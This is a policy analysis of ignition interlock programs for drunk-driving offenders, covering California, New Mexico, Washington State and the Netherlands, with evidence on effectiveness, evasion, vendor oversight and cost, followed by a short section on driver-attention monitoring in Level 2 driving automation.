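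People who most needed to drive were the most likely to accept an interlock. The DMV matched the groups on driving record and demographic characteristics, but not on whether someone had a long commute. Part of the difference in crashes may therefore be due to who installs the device. If so, extending interlock licenses to the remaining offenders would add fewer crashes per person than the table suggests.

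Another possibility is that these drivers are dangerous even when sober. The DMV cites a 1985 study that distinguished problem drinking from problem driving among drunk-driving offenders. An interlock addresses only the drinking. This explanation complements the one that these drivers drive more, because extra miles do more harm when the driver is bad. However, it can't account for the gap alone, since the suspended drivers were offenders too.

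The published results are not detailed enough to settle the question. The main analysis counted every reported crash, without separating those in which the offender was at fault or had been drinking. According to a footnote, preliminary checks found the same pattern in at-fault, drinking and injury crashes. An increase in drinking crashes would count against the idea that interlock users merely have more sober ones. But the increase could have come after the devices were removed, or because users drove so many more miles that drinking crashes rose even though the device reduced drunk driving per mile. The footnote gives no figures or dates, so these explanations cannot be told apart.

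The DMV concluded that the extra crashes might cancel out the program's benefit. It argued that the state wants less drunk driving only because it wants fewer deaths and injuries, so crashes are the proper measure of success. About 35 to 43 percent of the crashes in the study involved an injury or death. The DMV recommended keeping a period of full suspension before any interlock license. It also suggested that a wider program might prevent thousands of drunk-driving offenses and add hundreds of crashes, but warned in the same document that its data could not support such estimates.

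The DMV is right that a legislature should count sober crashes, but suspended drivers are a poor comparison, because almost any group would crash less if the state took away their licenses. The intention-to-treat analysis is closer to the choice California faced, because offenders in the other counties were under the state's ordinary rules, which let many of them drive again without an interlock. In that analysis, the difference in crashes nearly disappears. First offenders outside the pilot counties had a 6.1 percent lower crash risk, which was barely significant (p = 0.045), and there was no significant difference among repeat offenders.

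### What happened when the pilot ended

California went ahead with a statewide program, but did not make interlocks mandatory for most first offenders. Since January 2019, Senate Bill 1046 has required an interlock for 12 to 48 months after a repeat offense or one that injured someone. For other first offenders the device is optional, although a judge may order it for up to six months, according to the state transportation agency (CalSTA, 2025). The statewide program is also a pilot, and its end date has been extended to December 31, 2032 (California DMV, *Statewide IID Pilot Program Extension*, 2026).

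The change made the rules stricter in 54 counties and looser in the four pilot counties, where most first offenders no longer needed an interlock. Hedin, Raphael and Shem Tov (2026), in *Preventing Driving Under the Influence (DUI)*, compared how outcomes changed in the two groups. In the 54 counties, the installation rate rose by about 25 percentage points and recidivism fell, both relative to the pilot counties. Dividing the change in outcomes by the change in installation estimates the device's effect on people who install it because the law requires it.

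On this estimate, installing an interlock within two years of an arrest reduces the chance of another drunk-driving arrest by 17 percent, of an alcohol-related crash by 25 percent, and of an alcohol-related crash that injures someone by 17 percent. These effects are much smaller than the two-thirds reduction usually quoted, partly because the researchers counted new arrests and crashes over the full two years after the arrest, including the months before the device was installed and after it was removed. Their method avoids comparing people who chose the interlock with people who refused it, which makes it more trustworthy than the DMV's comparison with suspended drivers.

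The comparison assumes that the two groups of counties would otherwise have changed in the same way. The pandemic began a year after the new law and disrupted the courts, and Los Angeles is so large that anything peculiar to it could affect the result. The estimates count only alcohol-related crashes, so they don't show whether total crashes rose or fell.

The effect across all offenders was small. If installing the device cuts re-arrests by 17 percent and the law changes the installation rate by 25 points, re-arrests among everyone arrested should change by only about 4 percent. That would be easy to miss in county conviction rates, which may be why Chapman and colleagues found no effect. In their earlier evaluation for the state, Hedin and colleagues found that the effect on re-arrests was largest for people arrested for the first time, most of whom are exempt from the statewide requirement.

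### State laws and alcohol-related deaths

Studies of whole states found more favorable results than the DMV did. *Impact of State Ignition Interlock Laws on Alcohol-Involved Crash Deaths* (Kaufman and Wiebe, 2016) compared 18 states that had made interlocks mandatory for all convicted drunk drivers with 32 that had not, using data from 1999 to 2013. From the third year after such a law, the adjusted rate was 4.7 alcohol-related deaths per 100,000 people a year, 15 percent below the 5.5 in the other states. *Ignition Interlock Laws* (McGinty and colleagues, 2017), which covered 1982 to 2013, found that laws covering all offenders were associated with a smaller fall of 7 percent in fatal crashes involving a driver over the legal limit.

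Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a similar figure in Washington State. According to the California DMV's account of their study, late-night single-vehicle crashes fell by 8 percent after Washington extended its interlock requirement to all first offenders in 2004, although only a third of the newly covered offenders installed one.

These findings and the DMV's can both be true, because the state studies counted deaths or crashes in which alcohol was likely involved, while the DMV's main analysis counted every reported crash, most of which injured nobody. If a law gets more offenders driving with interlocks, drunk-driving crashes can fall while crashes by sober drivers rise.

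The studies also use different baselines. The DMV compared driving with an interlock to license suspension. A state study compares it partly to driving without an interlock, because in states without a universal interlock law, many offenders get ordinary or restricted licenses back and others drive illegally.

Even so, 15 percent is hard to explain by the device alone. In California, most drivers in fatal crashes who had used alcohol or drugs had no earlier drunk-driving conviction, so their cars could not have had an interlock. Suppose that 30 percent of such drivers had a recent conviction, that 40 percent of those installed an interlock, and that it prevented 65 percent of their fatal drunk crashes. Deaths would fall by about 8 percent (0.30 × 0.40 × 0.65), and by less once drivers started removing the devices. A larger effect would require the law to deter people who had never been convicted,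 and Chapman and colleagues found no sign of that in California.

States that adopt strict interlock laws may also act against drunk driving in other ways, and a comparison between states cannot fully separate the effects of these measures. Kaufman and Wiebe's confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 1.5 deaths per 100,000, or roughly 2 to 27 percent, so the effect could be much smaller than their estimate. The lower part of that range fits better with the California results and with the number of people who actually install the device.

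Trends in a single state are even less reliable. Alcohol-related deaths in California rose from 956 in 2018, the last year before the statewide program, to 1,166 in 2021. Hedin and colleagues do not blame the law, because deaths rose similarly in the rest of the country.

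## New Mexico: other cars, tampering and detection

New Mexico's 2005 law was the first in the US to require an interlock for everyone convicted of drunk driving, according to a Fox News report from just before the governor signed it. The requirement lasts one year after a first offense, two years after a second and three after a third. From the fourth offense on, the requirement lasts for life, with a review every five years.

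New Mexico expanded its interlock program in steps. A 1999 law gave judges the option of ordering the device for second and third offenses, but only about 150 interlocks were in use by 2002. A law in force from January 2003 covered repeat offenders and the more serious first offenders. *Evaluation of the New Mexico Ignition Interlock Program* (Marques, Voas and colleagues, 2010) reports that by 2007 the state had 36 interlocks per 10,000 residents, more than twice the rate of any other state, and that yearly installations equalled about half of convictions. A program of that size includes many people who do not want the device, and the state's records document some of their responses to it.

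### The car at the time of re-arrest

Interlock researchers had long assumed that drivers who reoffend during the program do so in another car. Marques and colleagues tested this by comparing license plates. Between July 1999 and March 2007, 15,109 offenders installed an interlock, and police re-arrested 379 of them (2.5 percent) for drunk driving while the device was in at least one of their cars. For 175 of the 379, the installation record and the arrest citation each listed a plate number. The plates matched in 41 cases (23 percent), so those drivers were in a car with an interlock. The other 134 were apparently in a different car.

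Voas reports the finding as 1.9 percent of offenders re-arrested in a car without an interlock, or 76 percent of all re-arrests in the group. He appears to be citing a 2007 conference paper he wrote with Richard Roth and Paul Marques. The 1.9 percent looks like an extrapolation from the 175 known cases, since applying the share among them to all 379 gives the same number.

More than half of the re-arrests therefore have no usable plate. The share in other cars would be 35 percent if every unknown case had involved an interlocked car, and 89 percent if none had. Neither extreme is likely, but the missing cases may differ from the known ones. The method would also miscount a driver who had changed plates. The 41 drivers in interlocked cars had not necessarily cheated the device. Some may have started the car sober and begun drinking on the road, or taken drugs, which an interlock cannot detect.

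Even with these limits, the figures suggest that a better device could achieve little. If the interlock had been impossible to defeat and no driver had responded by switching cars, the re-arrest rate would have dropped only from 2.5 to 1.9 percent. Driving another car is also much harder to detect than tampering. An attempt to defeat the interlock usually leaves a trace in its recorder, but when an offender drives another car, the record shows only that the interlocked car was parked, as it would if the offender had stayed at home.

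Switching cars takes some effort, however. Between 1999 and 2002, New Mexico judges ordered some repeat offenders to install interlocks even though their licenses were still revoked and they could not legally drive. While the device was in the car, these offenders' re-arrest rate was about 65 percent lower than the rate for similar offenders with revoked licenses and no interlock. If they could all have found another car easily, the interlock should have made little difference. The offenders were not randomly assigned, so part of the gap may reflect who complied with the order, but many people who drive illegally evidently use their own car.

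### Claims to have no car

An offender can avoid the interlock by telling the judge that they have no car or do not intend to drive. New Mexico judges often let such offenders sign a statement to that effect instead of ordering the device. The probation officers whom Marques and colleagues interviewed thought these statements were meaningless, because offenders often had access to a car.

A court can do little to check whether a person has access to a car, because registration records show who owns a car but not who can use it. A promise not to drive is even harder to test, because it concerns the future. Some of these claims are true, and judges are reluctant to require an interlock for a person who has no car to install it in.

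The state knows that nearly every offender had the use of a car on the day of the arrest. Campaigners in New Mexico proposed immobilizing that car until the offender installed an interlock or won an appeal. They also wanted to stop offenders from registering any car without the device, and to warn household members about the penalties for lending them such a car. The legislature had adopted none of these proposals by the time of the evaluation.

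### House arrest as the alternative

Judges in Santa Fe County took a different approach, which made it less attractive to claim to have no car or no plan to drive. From June 2003 to May 2005, the county's three magistrate judges ordered an interlock for everyone convicted of drunk driving. Anyone who made that claim got house arrest with an electronic bracelet instead. They could leave home for work or medical care, and the bracelet did not test for alcohol. Roth, Voas and Marques (2009) studied the results in *A note on the effectiveness of the house-arrest alternative*, and Marques and colleagues studied them later.

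Of the 1,145 people convicted in the magistrate court, 814 (71 percent) installed an interlock between their arrest and one year after conviction. The rate was 13 percent in courts outside the county and 28 percent for a Santa Fe municipal judge who joined for half of the period and did not order interlocks for less serious first offenses. A court in Hancock County, Indiana, had earlier reached 62 percent with the same threat.

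House arrest explains only part of the gap between 71 and 13 percent. The magistrates ordered interlocks for less serious first offenders, a decision the law then left to each judge. Compliance monitors also met offenders right after sentencing and oversaw the installation. Staffing alone may matter a good deal, since installations in Albuquerque rose sharply after the courts there got money for three probation officers.

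The county's compliance officer estimated that 25 to 30 percent of offenders at first chose the threatened house arrest over an interlock, but that many of them later came back with a car and only 10 to 15 percent of offenders ended up confined. By these estimates, about half of those who had turned down the interlock were able to install one.

One worry was that people forced into the program would evade the device more often. In the first year, 4.2 percent of interlock users in Santa Fe reoffended, compared with 2.8 percent of those statewide. But in both places, interlock users' adjusted risk was about 60 percent lower than that of offenders without interlocks, and Marques and colleagues conclude that pressuring offenders to install the device does not make it less effective. The evidence for this is limited, because the confidence interval for Santa Fe runs from a 32 percent reduction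 to a 78 percent one. As more offenders install the device, those who still refuse are also likely to be a riskier group, which makes interlock users look better by comparison.

Figures for everyone convicted avoid that second problem. After the January 2003 law, the share of offenders re-arrested within a year fell 29 percent in Santa Fe County, from 8.7 to 6.2 percent, and 16 percent across New Mexico, from 8.0 to 6.7 percent. The larger fall in Santa Fe is consistent with more interlocks leading to fewer offenses. But the county's rate started higher and might have fallen anyway, and a federally supported enforcement campaign was under way in the state at the same time.

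The benefit again faded after removal. Over three years, interlock users in Santa Fe had a 15 percent lower risk than other offenders there, a difference that was not statistically significant. The statewide reduction was 29 percent. NHTSA's two-page summary of the research, *Evaluation of the New Mexico Ignition Interlock Program* (2010), seems to misreport these reductions as re-arrest rates. It says the county had fewer re-arrests (15 percent) than the state (29 percent), but the figures show a smaller benefit in Santa Fe.

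The installation result is still striking compared with uptake in New Mexico's voluntary program. Since 2003, nearly anyone in the state whose license was revoked for drunk driving has been able to get a special license to drive a car with an interlock. Marques and colleagues identified 15,693 people whose licenses had been revoked for ten years after a third conviction. Only 1,545 of them (9.8 percent) had obtained the special license within about three years, though some may not have known about it.

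A ten-year ban pushed far fewer people into the program than house arrest did, though the ban sounds harsher. Police seldom catch revoked drivers, whereas a bracelet shows whether its wearer is at home. To raise the installation rate, refusing the interlock has to be worse in practice than accepting it, which depends more on enforcement than on the length of the penalty.

Using house arrest to discourage people from refusing an interlock has drawbacks. It needs public money, which poorer and rural counties may not have, and it confines people who truly have no car and so can't install an interlock. It also doesn't stop someone from installing the interlock in one car and driving drunk in another.

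The Santa Fe policy ended in 2005, when a district judge ruled that magistrates could not substitute house arrest, a general penalty, for the specific penalty the legislature had chosen. The county's installation rate then declined. A proposal to write electronic monitoring into the law, for people who claimed they would not drive, failed in 2007.

### Tampering and its countermeasures

Drivers who do use the interlocked car can cheat in three main ways. They can start it with someone else's breath, interfere with the device, or avoid the retests once the engine is running. The table also includes driving another car, for comparison. Its figures for interference and retests come from the interlock records of 5,885 New Mexico offenders.

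| Way of evading the interlock | Measured rate in New Mexico | Main countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
| Driving another car | 77% of re-arrests with known plates | Mileage checks, cameras |
| Someone else's breath | Not measured | Retests, a learned way of blowing, cameras |
| Interfering with the device | 26% of drivers had at least one recorded attempt at circumvention | Data recorder, service visits |
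| Avoiding retests | 73% of drivers refused at least one | Alarm, data recorder |

Nobody knows how often someone else blows into an interlock for the driver, because a device without a camera cannot identify who is blowing. Several New Mexico judges had heard of offenders who taught a child or another relative to do it. Retests make this harder. Since the 1990s, many devices have also required a particular technique, such as humming while blowing, which an untrained helper will get wrong.

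Cameras address the problem more directly by photographing whoever gives the sample. They can also reveal some use of other cars. For example, if an offender swaps cars with a spouse who does not drink, the pictures will show the spouse at the wheel of the interlocked car. Voas considers cameras promising but gives no measured effect on re-arrests.

The data recorder and the service visit handle interference better than any other type of cheating. Mayer says offenders often try it in the first few weeks and then give up as they learn that the attempts fail and that the device records them. The threat of punishment presumably helps, although closer monitoring in Maryland's third trial had no clear effect on disconnections.

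The high figure for refused retests is harder to interpret. A driver may miss a retest because of drinking or heavy traffic, and offenders in New Mexico complained that blowing into the device while driving felt unsafe. Of the retests that drivers took, only 0.29 percent showed too much alcohol, compared with 0.68 percent of tests at the start of a trip. The retest figure probably leaves out some of the worst results, because drivers who expect to fail have a strong reason not to blow.

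In New Mexico, failed breath tests predicted re-arrest, but recorded circumvention and refused retests did not. Marques and colleagues suspect the data were too inconsistent, because each interlock company defined these events in its own way. Mayer's account suggests another reason. If many ordinary users try to beat the device once or twice at the beginning, a recorded attempt will not distinguish them from drivers who keep looking for a way around it.

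Programs usually guard against the use of other cars by checking mileage. The service provider reads the odometer at each visit and reports a car that has barely moved. Some states set an expected mileage, based for instance on the offender's commute, and can penalize a shortfall that has no good explanation. In 2014, Voas found it unclear what officials did with the reports. New Mexico later made driving the interlock-equipped car a condition for getting a full license back. According to MADD's *State law overview 2022 all states* (2022), an offender must show "verified active usage" of the interlock and at least six months of driving without tampering.

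These checks can identify a car that the offender has stopped driving. They are much less effective when the offender commutes in the interlocked car and takes another one to the bar, because the mileage will look normal. Courts can partly address this by requiring a breath test on the interlock even on days when the car stays parked.

A more thorough solution is to monitor the person instead of the car. Alcohol-sensing ankle bracelets detect the roughly 1 percent of alcohol that leaves the body through the skin, whichever car the wearer drives. More than 50,000 of the leading model were in use by 2014, according to its manufacturer. But the bracelet is a much broader restriction than the interlock, because it enforces a ban on drinking, while the interlock was meant to let people drink as long as they did not then drive.

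### Certification and the vendors

The first federal model specifications, issued in 1992, were lenient because early sensors were poor. They set the limit at 0.025, but a device met them if it blocked 90 percent of starts at a concentration of 0.035, and they allowed even more error in extreme heat or cold. The 2013 version is stricter, but as of 2019 NHTSA had no list of devices that meet its specifications, according to Mayer, so each state still relied on its own approval process.

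A laboratory test cannot show whether a mechanic has installed a particular unit properly, or whether the company reports what the unit records, so the states have to supervise installation and reporting themselves.

In New Mexico, vendors working under the same state rules seem to have had different results. After adjustment for age, prior offenses and other factors, customers of one large vendor were 57 percent less likely to be re-arrested during the program than customers of another. Once the devices were removed, the vendor no longer helped to predict re-arrest. An interlock that was easier to cheat, or laxer service, at the second vendor would explain this pattern better than safer customers at the first, whose advantage should have lasted. Marques and colleagues found no clear reason for the difference, and one of the smaller vendors was leaving the state during the study, which may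 have distorted the comparison.

The vendor is usually also the first to see evidence of a violation. It decides which events to report, and the offender pays its fee, about $65 a month in New Mexico at the time. *Interlock Data Utilization* (Taylor, Voas and colleagues, 2017) studied nine states and found no common definition of a violation. States that let vendors filter the data generally spent less on monitoring, but the paper warns that filtering by vendors leads to inconsistent reports and raises "questions of conflict of interest".

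Vendors can have an incentive to report too few violations or too many. If offenders can choose among companies, a vendor known for reporting everything may lose customers to a more lenient one. But where violations extend the interlock term, each reported violation can bring the vendor more months of fees. A state that sees only the filtered reports would struggle to detect either bias.

Two New Mexico district attorneys told Marques and colleagues that some interlock companies did not report minor violations. A judge and a prosecutor had heard that companies took bribes to hide violations, but neither offered evidence. The researchers caution that it was hard to separate hearsay from real problems in these interviews.

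They did document a gap in the state's own supervision. With one minor exception, no authority in New Mexico reviewed the records of offenders who had voluntarily installed an interlock to get the special license, so only the companies monitored these drivers. The researchers knew of no case in which someone had exploited this, but such a case could easily have gone unnoticed.

Some states now have vendors upload their data automatically to a central database, which gives officials a record they can check themselves. But Taylor and colleagues found that verifying violations and handling appeals still takes many staff.

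## Washington State and the Netherlands: who can afford the device

In New Mexico, many offenders who said they had no car found one when the alternative was house arrest. Others may go without an interlock because of its price, which offenders usually pay themselves. Auditors in Washington State compared installation rates with drivers' earnings. A court in the Netherlands struck down the central rule of a national program partly because of the price.

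### How many install in Washington

Washington requires an interlock after every drunk-driving conviction, for at least one year after a first offense, five after a second and ten after a third. Offenders who never install the device can never legally drive again. In 2024 the legislature asked its audit committee, JLARC, to find out how many comply. JLARC's *Ignition Interlock Device Compliance and Monitoring* (2026) covers 65,782 drivers convicted between January 2018 and June 2025. By June 2025, 27 percent had completed the requirement and 14 percent had a device in the car. The total of 41 percent is close to the rate in California's pilot.

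Other estimates for Washington are lower. Washington State Patrol's *Ignition Interlock Device Compliance* (2025) reports that about 21,000 drivers take part at any given time and an estimated 68,000 are "not in compliance", which implies a compliance rate of 24 percent. This count probably understates installation, because drivers leave it when they finish the program, while those who never install a device stay in it indefinitely. JLARC's method avoids that problem, though it includes people convicted shortly before June 2025, who had little time to install a device.

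The phrase "not in compliance" is also too strong, since a person who stops driving is obeying the law. Some of the 59 percent without a device have presumably stopped. Others have no car, or cannot drive legally even with an interlock because the state suspended their license for another offense. The rest are driving illegally. JLARC could not determine the size of each group because no agency records who has stopped driving.

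### Income and installation

To study the effect of income, JLARC matched the driving and wage records of about 8,000 people convicted between August 2023 and November 2024. Their median income was $28,000 a year, compared with $56,000 for all workers in the state, and more than a quarter earned less than $10,000. An interlock costs about $2,700 a year whatever the driver earns, so it is hardest on the poorest drivers, much as a fixed compliance cost is hardest on small AI companies.

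| Annual wages | Share who installed the device | A year's interlock cost as a share of wages |
|---|---|---|
| Under $10,000 | 30% | More than 26% |
| $20,000 to $30,000 | 45% | 9 to 13% |
| $50,000 to $60,000 | 61% | 4 to 5% |
| $90,000 to $100,000 | 69% | About 3% |
| $100,000 or more | 74% | Under 3% |

JLARC then used a logistic regression to estimate how the odds of installing the device vary with income, the length of the requirement and the travel time to a service center, holding other factors constant. It estimated that each additional $10,000 in wages goes with about 22 percent higher odds of installing. Drivers with a requirement of five or ten years had about 21 percent lower odds than those with one year. They face a much larger total bill, but they are also repeat offenders, who may differ in other ways. Travel time made almost no difference. Rural drivers live an average of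 38 minutes from a service center and urban drivers 10, yet 40 percent of rural drivers and 41 percent of urban drivers installed the device.

Judges, defense attorneys, police and safety advocates told JLARC that cost keeps people from installing interlocks. The figures fit that view but do not prove it, because low-wage drivers may also be less likely to own a car or more likely to have a second suspension, and JLARC had no usable data on either.

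JLARC's measure of income is also a problem, because it added up wages from the quarter before the conviction and the three quarters after it. Someone who cannot legally drive may lose a job or work fewer hours, so some drivers may have low wages because they did not install the device. Earnings from before the arrest would be a better measure. The wage records also leave out people who were unemployed, self-employed or working in another state, so JLARC thinks its sample is somewhat better paid than the whole group.

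Cost seems to be part of the explanation. The installation rate rises by 15 points between the lowest bracket and the $20,000s but by only 8 points between the $50,000s and the $90,000s, as we would expect if the price matters most to people with the least money. But the rate keeps rising among people who could easily pay $2,700, so something else must contribute too. Better-paid drivers may need a car more for work, or have more to lose if police catch them driving illegally.

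Santa Fe's high installation rate under the threat of house arrest also suggests that many offenders can find the money. The price still matters, because a state can encourage installation by reducing what offenders pay as well as by making the penalty for refusing harsher.

JLARC's analysis shows how installation varies with income, but not how many more people would install the device if it cost less. Washington could test this by offering free devices to a random half of low-income offenders and comparing installation rates. Without an experiment, researchers could compare drivers just below the income limit for aid with those just above it, who should be alike in most other respects. However, drivers can also qualify for aid in other ways, which would make the comparison less reliable.

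### Washington's aid scheme

Washington has helped low-income drivers pay for interlocks since 2008. The Department of Licensing runs the scheme and funds it with a $21 monthly fee that other drivers with interlocks pay. Drivers qualify if they receive certain state benefits, have a court-appointed attorney, or have a household income below 125 percent of the federal poverty level. In 2025 that income limit was $19,563 a year for a person living alone.

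| Item | Typical cost for one year | Maximum aid |
|---|---|---|
| Lease of the device | $1,800 | $960 |
| Installation and removal | $350 | $160 |
| Calibration | $180 | $0 |
| Fee that funds the aid | $252 | $252 (waived) |
| State Patrol fees | $70 | $0 |
| Total | $2,652 | $1,372 |

Even with the full reimbursement, a driver earning $10,000 would have to spend about 13 percent of that income on the interlock. High-risk insurance and court fines can bring the total cost to $5,000 before aid. The reimbursement rates have not changed since 2014.

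About 1,900 drivers receive aid in a given month, or 11 percent of those with a device. Many more probably qualify. In JLARC's sample, 39 percent earned less than the income limit for a single person, and in Pierce County 52 percent of drivers who had to install an interlock before trial qualified for a court-appointed attorney. These figures include people who never install the device, so they can't be compared directly with the 11 percent. But if a third of the low earners in the sample install it, they make up more than a quarter of all installers. On that rough estimate, fewer than half of eligible installers receive aid.

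JLARC mostly blames the way the department runs the scheme. In fiscal year 2025 the department approved 63 percent of 4,632 applicants, and it turned people down more often for missing documents than for having too much income. It has done little to tell courts, attorneys and drivers about the aid, and its staff have given contradictory information about reimbursement. Some service centers take the discount off the bill at once, while others charge the full price and pay the driver back later, which does little to help drivers without savings. The department has never decided whether to give a little money to many people or more to the neediest, and it has no target for installations.

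In its response to the audit, the Washington State Department of Licensing (2026) agreed that the scheme needs clear goals and described a review of how it informs drivers. JLARC wants the goals in place by January 2027.

Even with better administration, the fund would soon run short of money. Between fiscal years 2019 and 2025, drivers paid in $27.2 million. The state spent $14.5 million on aid, and the legislature used $15.7 million for highway safety projects, administration and studies. Spending the whole fee on aid would help, but only until about 18 percent of drivers with interlocks received aid. The fund breaks even at that share because, for a one-year term, each driver on full aid costs it $1,120 in cash and each paying driver contributes $252. Above that share, the state would have to cut the reimbursement, raise the fee or find other money.

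Raising the fee would make the device more expensive for people just above the income limit, who are already fairly unlikely to install it. Some legislators wanted to spend less instead, but a bill to limit the aid, introduced in January 2025, had died by March 2026 (BillTrack50, 2025).

North Carolina places the cost on the interlock companies. The North Carolina General Assembly's *Affordability of ignition interlock system* requires a company to install and remove the device for free for drivers who are at or below 150 percent of the poverty line or receive certain benefits, and to charge them half the usual monthly rate. At Washington's prices, this would be worth roughly as much as Washington's aid, and North Carolina has no fund that could run out. But the company that bears the cost also decides on the application, so it has a reason to refuse. Rejected applicants can ask the state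 to review the decision.

### The Dutch alcohol lock program

The Netherlands began ordering interlocks in December 2011. The driver licensing agency, the CBR, issued the orders separately from any criminal case. It had to order an interlock for experienced drivers caught with 1.3 to 1.8 grams of alcohol per liter of blood (0.13 to 0.18 in American units). For new drivers, the range started at 1.0. An order canceled the driver's license. The driver could then either get a restricted license for a car with an interlock, for at least two years, or go without a license for five years.

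According to Brouwer's *Alcoholslot* (2025), drivers paid the full cost of taking part, about €4,500 over the two years. In a written answer to the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2013), the infrastructure minister confirmed that drivers could pay in installments but that there was no special arrangement for people who would lose their jobs because they could not afford the program. Drivers chose between the interlock and five years without a license. The CBR could not consider personal circumstances, which the minister defended as treating everyone equally.

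Participation was higher than the 20 percent the government had forecast. The official evaluation, *Evaluatie alcoholslotprogramma* (2014), counted 10,536 orders up to July 31, 2014, and 5,029 people taking part on that day, or 48 percent. The rate would be about 52 percent by JLARC's method, which includes the 494 people who had already finished. Some of the remaining drivers were still enrolling, since drivers took about 130 days on average to go from the order to driving with the device.

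Among 192 participants who answered a survey, 51 percent said they had joined because they would otherwise lose their license for five years, and 45 percent because they needed it for work. The CBR listed high costs among the main reasons for staying out, along with having no car, choosing other transport and waiting for a court case or appeal to end. Cost clearly kept some people out, but the CBR did not measure how often this or any other reason applied. Of the 414 people who left the program early, 11 percent had missed a payment, while 42 percent had produced too many bad breath-test results. The sole supplier reported more and more requests for payment plans.

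Truck and bus drivers who could afford the Dutch program still lost their professional license for at least two years, because the program did not allow interlocks in their vehicles. Washington avoids this by letting offenders drive an employer's vehicle without a device during working hours, and 548 drivers had that exemption in June 2025. The Dutch government changed its rule in April 2014. Drivers who depended on a truck or bus license for their income would take a course on alcohol and driving instead of joining the interlock program, or a fitness examination if they had taken the course in the previous five years (Staatscourant, the official gazette, 2014).

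The exemption protected truck drivers' jobs by removing the safeguard altogether. A Christian Democratic member of the Dutch lower house objected that these drivers would now keep their licenses and have no interlock even in their private cars, a lighter penalty than ordinary motorists received.

### The rulings of March 2015

Dutch courts at first accepted the program's price. In October 2013 the Council of State, the highest administrative court, treated it as a deliberate choice by the legislature. By June 2014 it was less willing to do so and ruled in favor of a truck driver with serious debts, finding that the program cost considerably more than the legislature had estimated and that not everyone could realistically pay. It cut his time without a license from five years to two. The government confirmed to the Tweede Kamer that a criminal court had also reduced a driver's sentence because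 of the program's cost.

Two rulings on consecutive days then ended new interlock orders. On March 3, 2015, the Supreme Court held that prosecutors could not try someone for drunk driving once an interlock order for the same offense was final. According to Brouwer, the court reasoned that both procedures punished the same conduct, protected similar interests, and had much the same consequences, since each severely restricted driving and required the offender to pay. Using both amounted to double punishment, and the legislature had made no rule to coordinate them. The ruling left the interlock orders in force.

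The Council of State decided the next day that the rule behind the orders was invalid. The case concerned a car mechanic who had to test-drive customers' cars and could not fit an interlock in each one. The court summarized its reasoning a week later in a similar case (Raad van State, 2015). It found that the minister who wrote the rule had not adequately weighed its possible consequences, and that the rule could have disproportionate effects in a substantial number of cases. The CBR had to issue an order whenever a driver met the criteria, so it could not consider personal circumstances. This violated Dutch administrative law, which requires measures to be proportionate.

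Neither court ruled out interlocks, or even charging offenders for them. The Council of State objected to imposing the same order on everyone, including people who could not pay, had no car or would lose their work.

The minister set out the consequences in a letter to parliament, *Maatregelen verkeersveiligheid* (Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Milieu, 2015). About 11,500 final orders stayed in force, and people who still refused to take part remained without a license. The CBR withdrew about 500 orders that were not yet final and refunded what those drivers had spent on the program. New offenders, more than 3,500 a year, would take the alcohol course, or a fitness examination if they had offended before.

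A second letter, *Maatregelen verkeersveiligheid* (Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Milieu, 2016), reports that the number of participants fell from about 4,000 before the ruling to fewer than 900 in September 2016. The supplier was losing money on its network of service stations and decided to withdraw. The minister concluded that the program had to end. Active participants in good standing could get an ordinary license and have the device removed by the end of the year. More than 4,000 people who had never taken part had to pass a medical examination before they could get an ordinary license.

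Doubts about whether interlocks worked were not the government's reason for ending the program. Earlier in 2016 it had told the Tweede Kamer (2016) about foreign studies in which interlock users reoffended 65 to 90 percent less than drivers without a license. The Dutch evaluation had come too early to measure reoffending.

Brouwer, a lawyer at a Dutch fund for crime victims, argues that better legislation could have saved the program. She wants the government to bring it back at a lower price, coordinate it with criminal cases, and allow for personal circumstances in the rules. Her reading of the rulings is convincing, because both courts left it to lawmakers to fix the rules. As of July 2025, ministers were still considering whether the CBR or the criminal courts should order the device. The CBR could reach many more drivers and act sooner, while a criminal case can take years.

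### Should offenders pay?

One argument for making offenders pay is that they chose to endanger others, and the interlock lets them drive when they would otherwise be banned. It seems unfair to ask sober taxpayers to fund that. The Dutch minister applied the same principle in the 2016 letter when she made more drivers pay for their own fitness examinations. User fees also let a program grow without a larger public budget, although the Dutch supplier's withdrawal shows how quickly such a program can fail when it loses users.

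Critics reply that an offender who cannot afford the permission has no choice. Two people with the same conviction then receive different penalties, because only one can drive to work. A wealthy offender also barely notices a cost that takes a quarter of a poor offender's wages.

The price of the device may also leave dangerous drivers on the road, but only if people who cannot pay keep driving. Washington does not know how many do. The record of the suspended drivers in Maryland's second trial makes it hard to assume that people without a device have stopped driving, although those drivers may have failed to comply for reasons other than money.

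A subsidy would probably reduce drunk driving among the people it persuaded to install an interlock. The best evidence is Hedin and colleagues' California study, which estimated the device's effect on people who installed it because the law required them to. Those people are likely to be more similar than volunteers to the people a subsidy would persuade. Crashes overall might still rise if the people it persuaded had not been driving before. The argument for a subsidy would then depend more on fairness and access to work than on safety.

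Advocates of strict interlock laws can also support aid. In *Mandatory Ignition Interlock Devices for All Convicted DUI Offenders* (2025), Responsibility.org, a nonprofit that campaigns against impaired driving, calls for interlocks even after a first offense and supports state aid for people who need it to install one. Washington's scheme is also consistent with the principle that offenders should pay, because other offenders fund it.

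That arrangement is weak because only people who install the device pay into the fund. Washington convicts roughly 8,800 drivers a year who must install an interlock. If 39 percent of them qualified for a free device and all of them installed it, one year of interlocks for each would cost about $9 million, more than twice what the fee now raises. Longer terms for repeat offenders would add to that. A charge on everyone convicted, scaled to income, could cover part of the cost without making the interlock more expensive.

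## Hands-free driving allowed only while the driver is monitored

Interlock programs lose many offenders because of the device's cost and the effort of installing it. In partial driving automation, software steers the car and controls its speed while the driver supervises. Cost and installation don't matter much here because the carmaker builds in the safeguard, which lets the software keep steering only while a sensor detects signs of attention. Nearly every user therefore has the safeguard, and its value depends on whether drivers who show those signs are watching the road.

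The standards body SAE International classes these systems as Level 2. Examples are Tesla's Autopilot, General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise. At Level 4, which includes Waymo's robotaxis, the software does all the driving under certain conditions and no human has to supervise.

### Sensors, warnings and lockouts

Carmakers mainly use two kinds of sensor to monitor drivers. A torque sensor measures the turning force on the steering wheel. People who hold the wheel usually turn it slightly, so the software counts a small force as a sign of attention. The sensor cannot detect where the driver is looking, and it can miss a hand that rests on the wheel without moving it. A camera in the cabin can track the driver's head and eyes instead, which makes hands-free driving possible to allow. The camera stops working if something covers the lens, and a driver can look at the road while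 thinking about something else.

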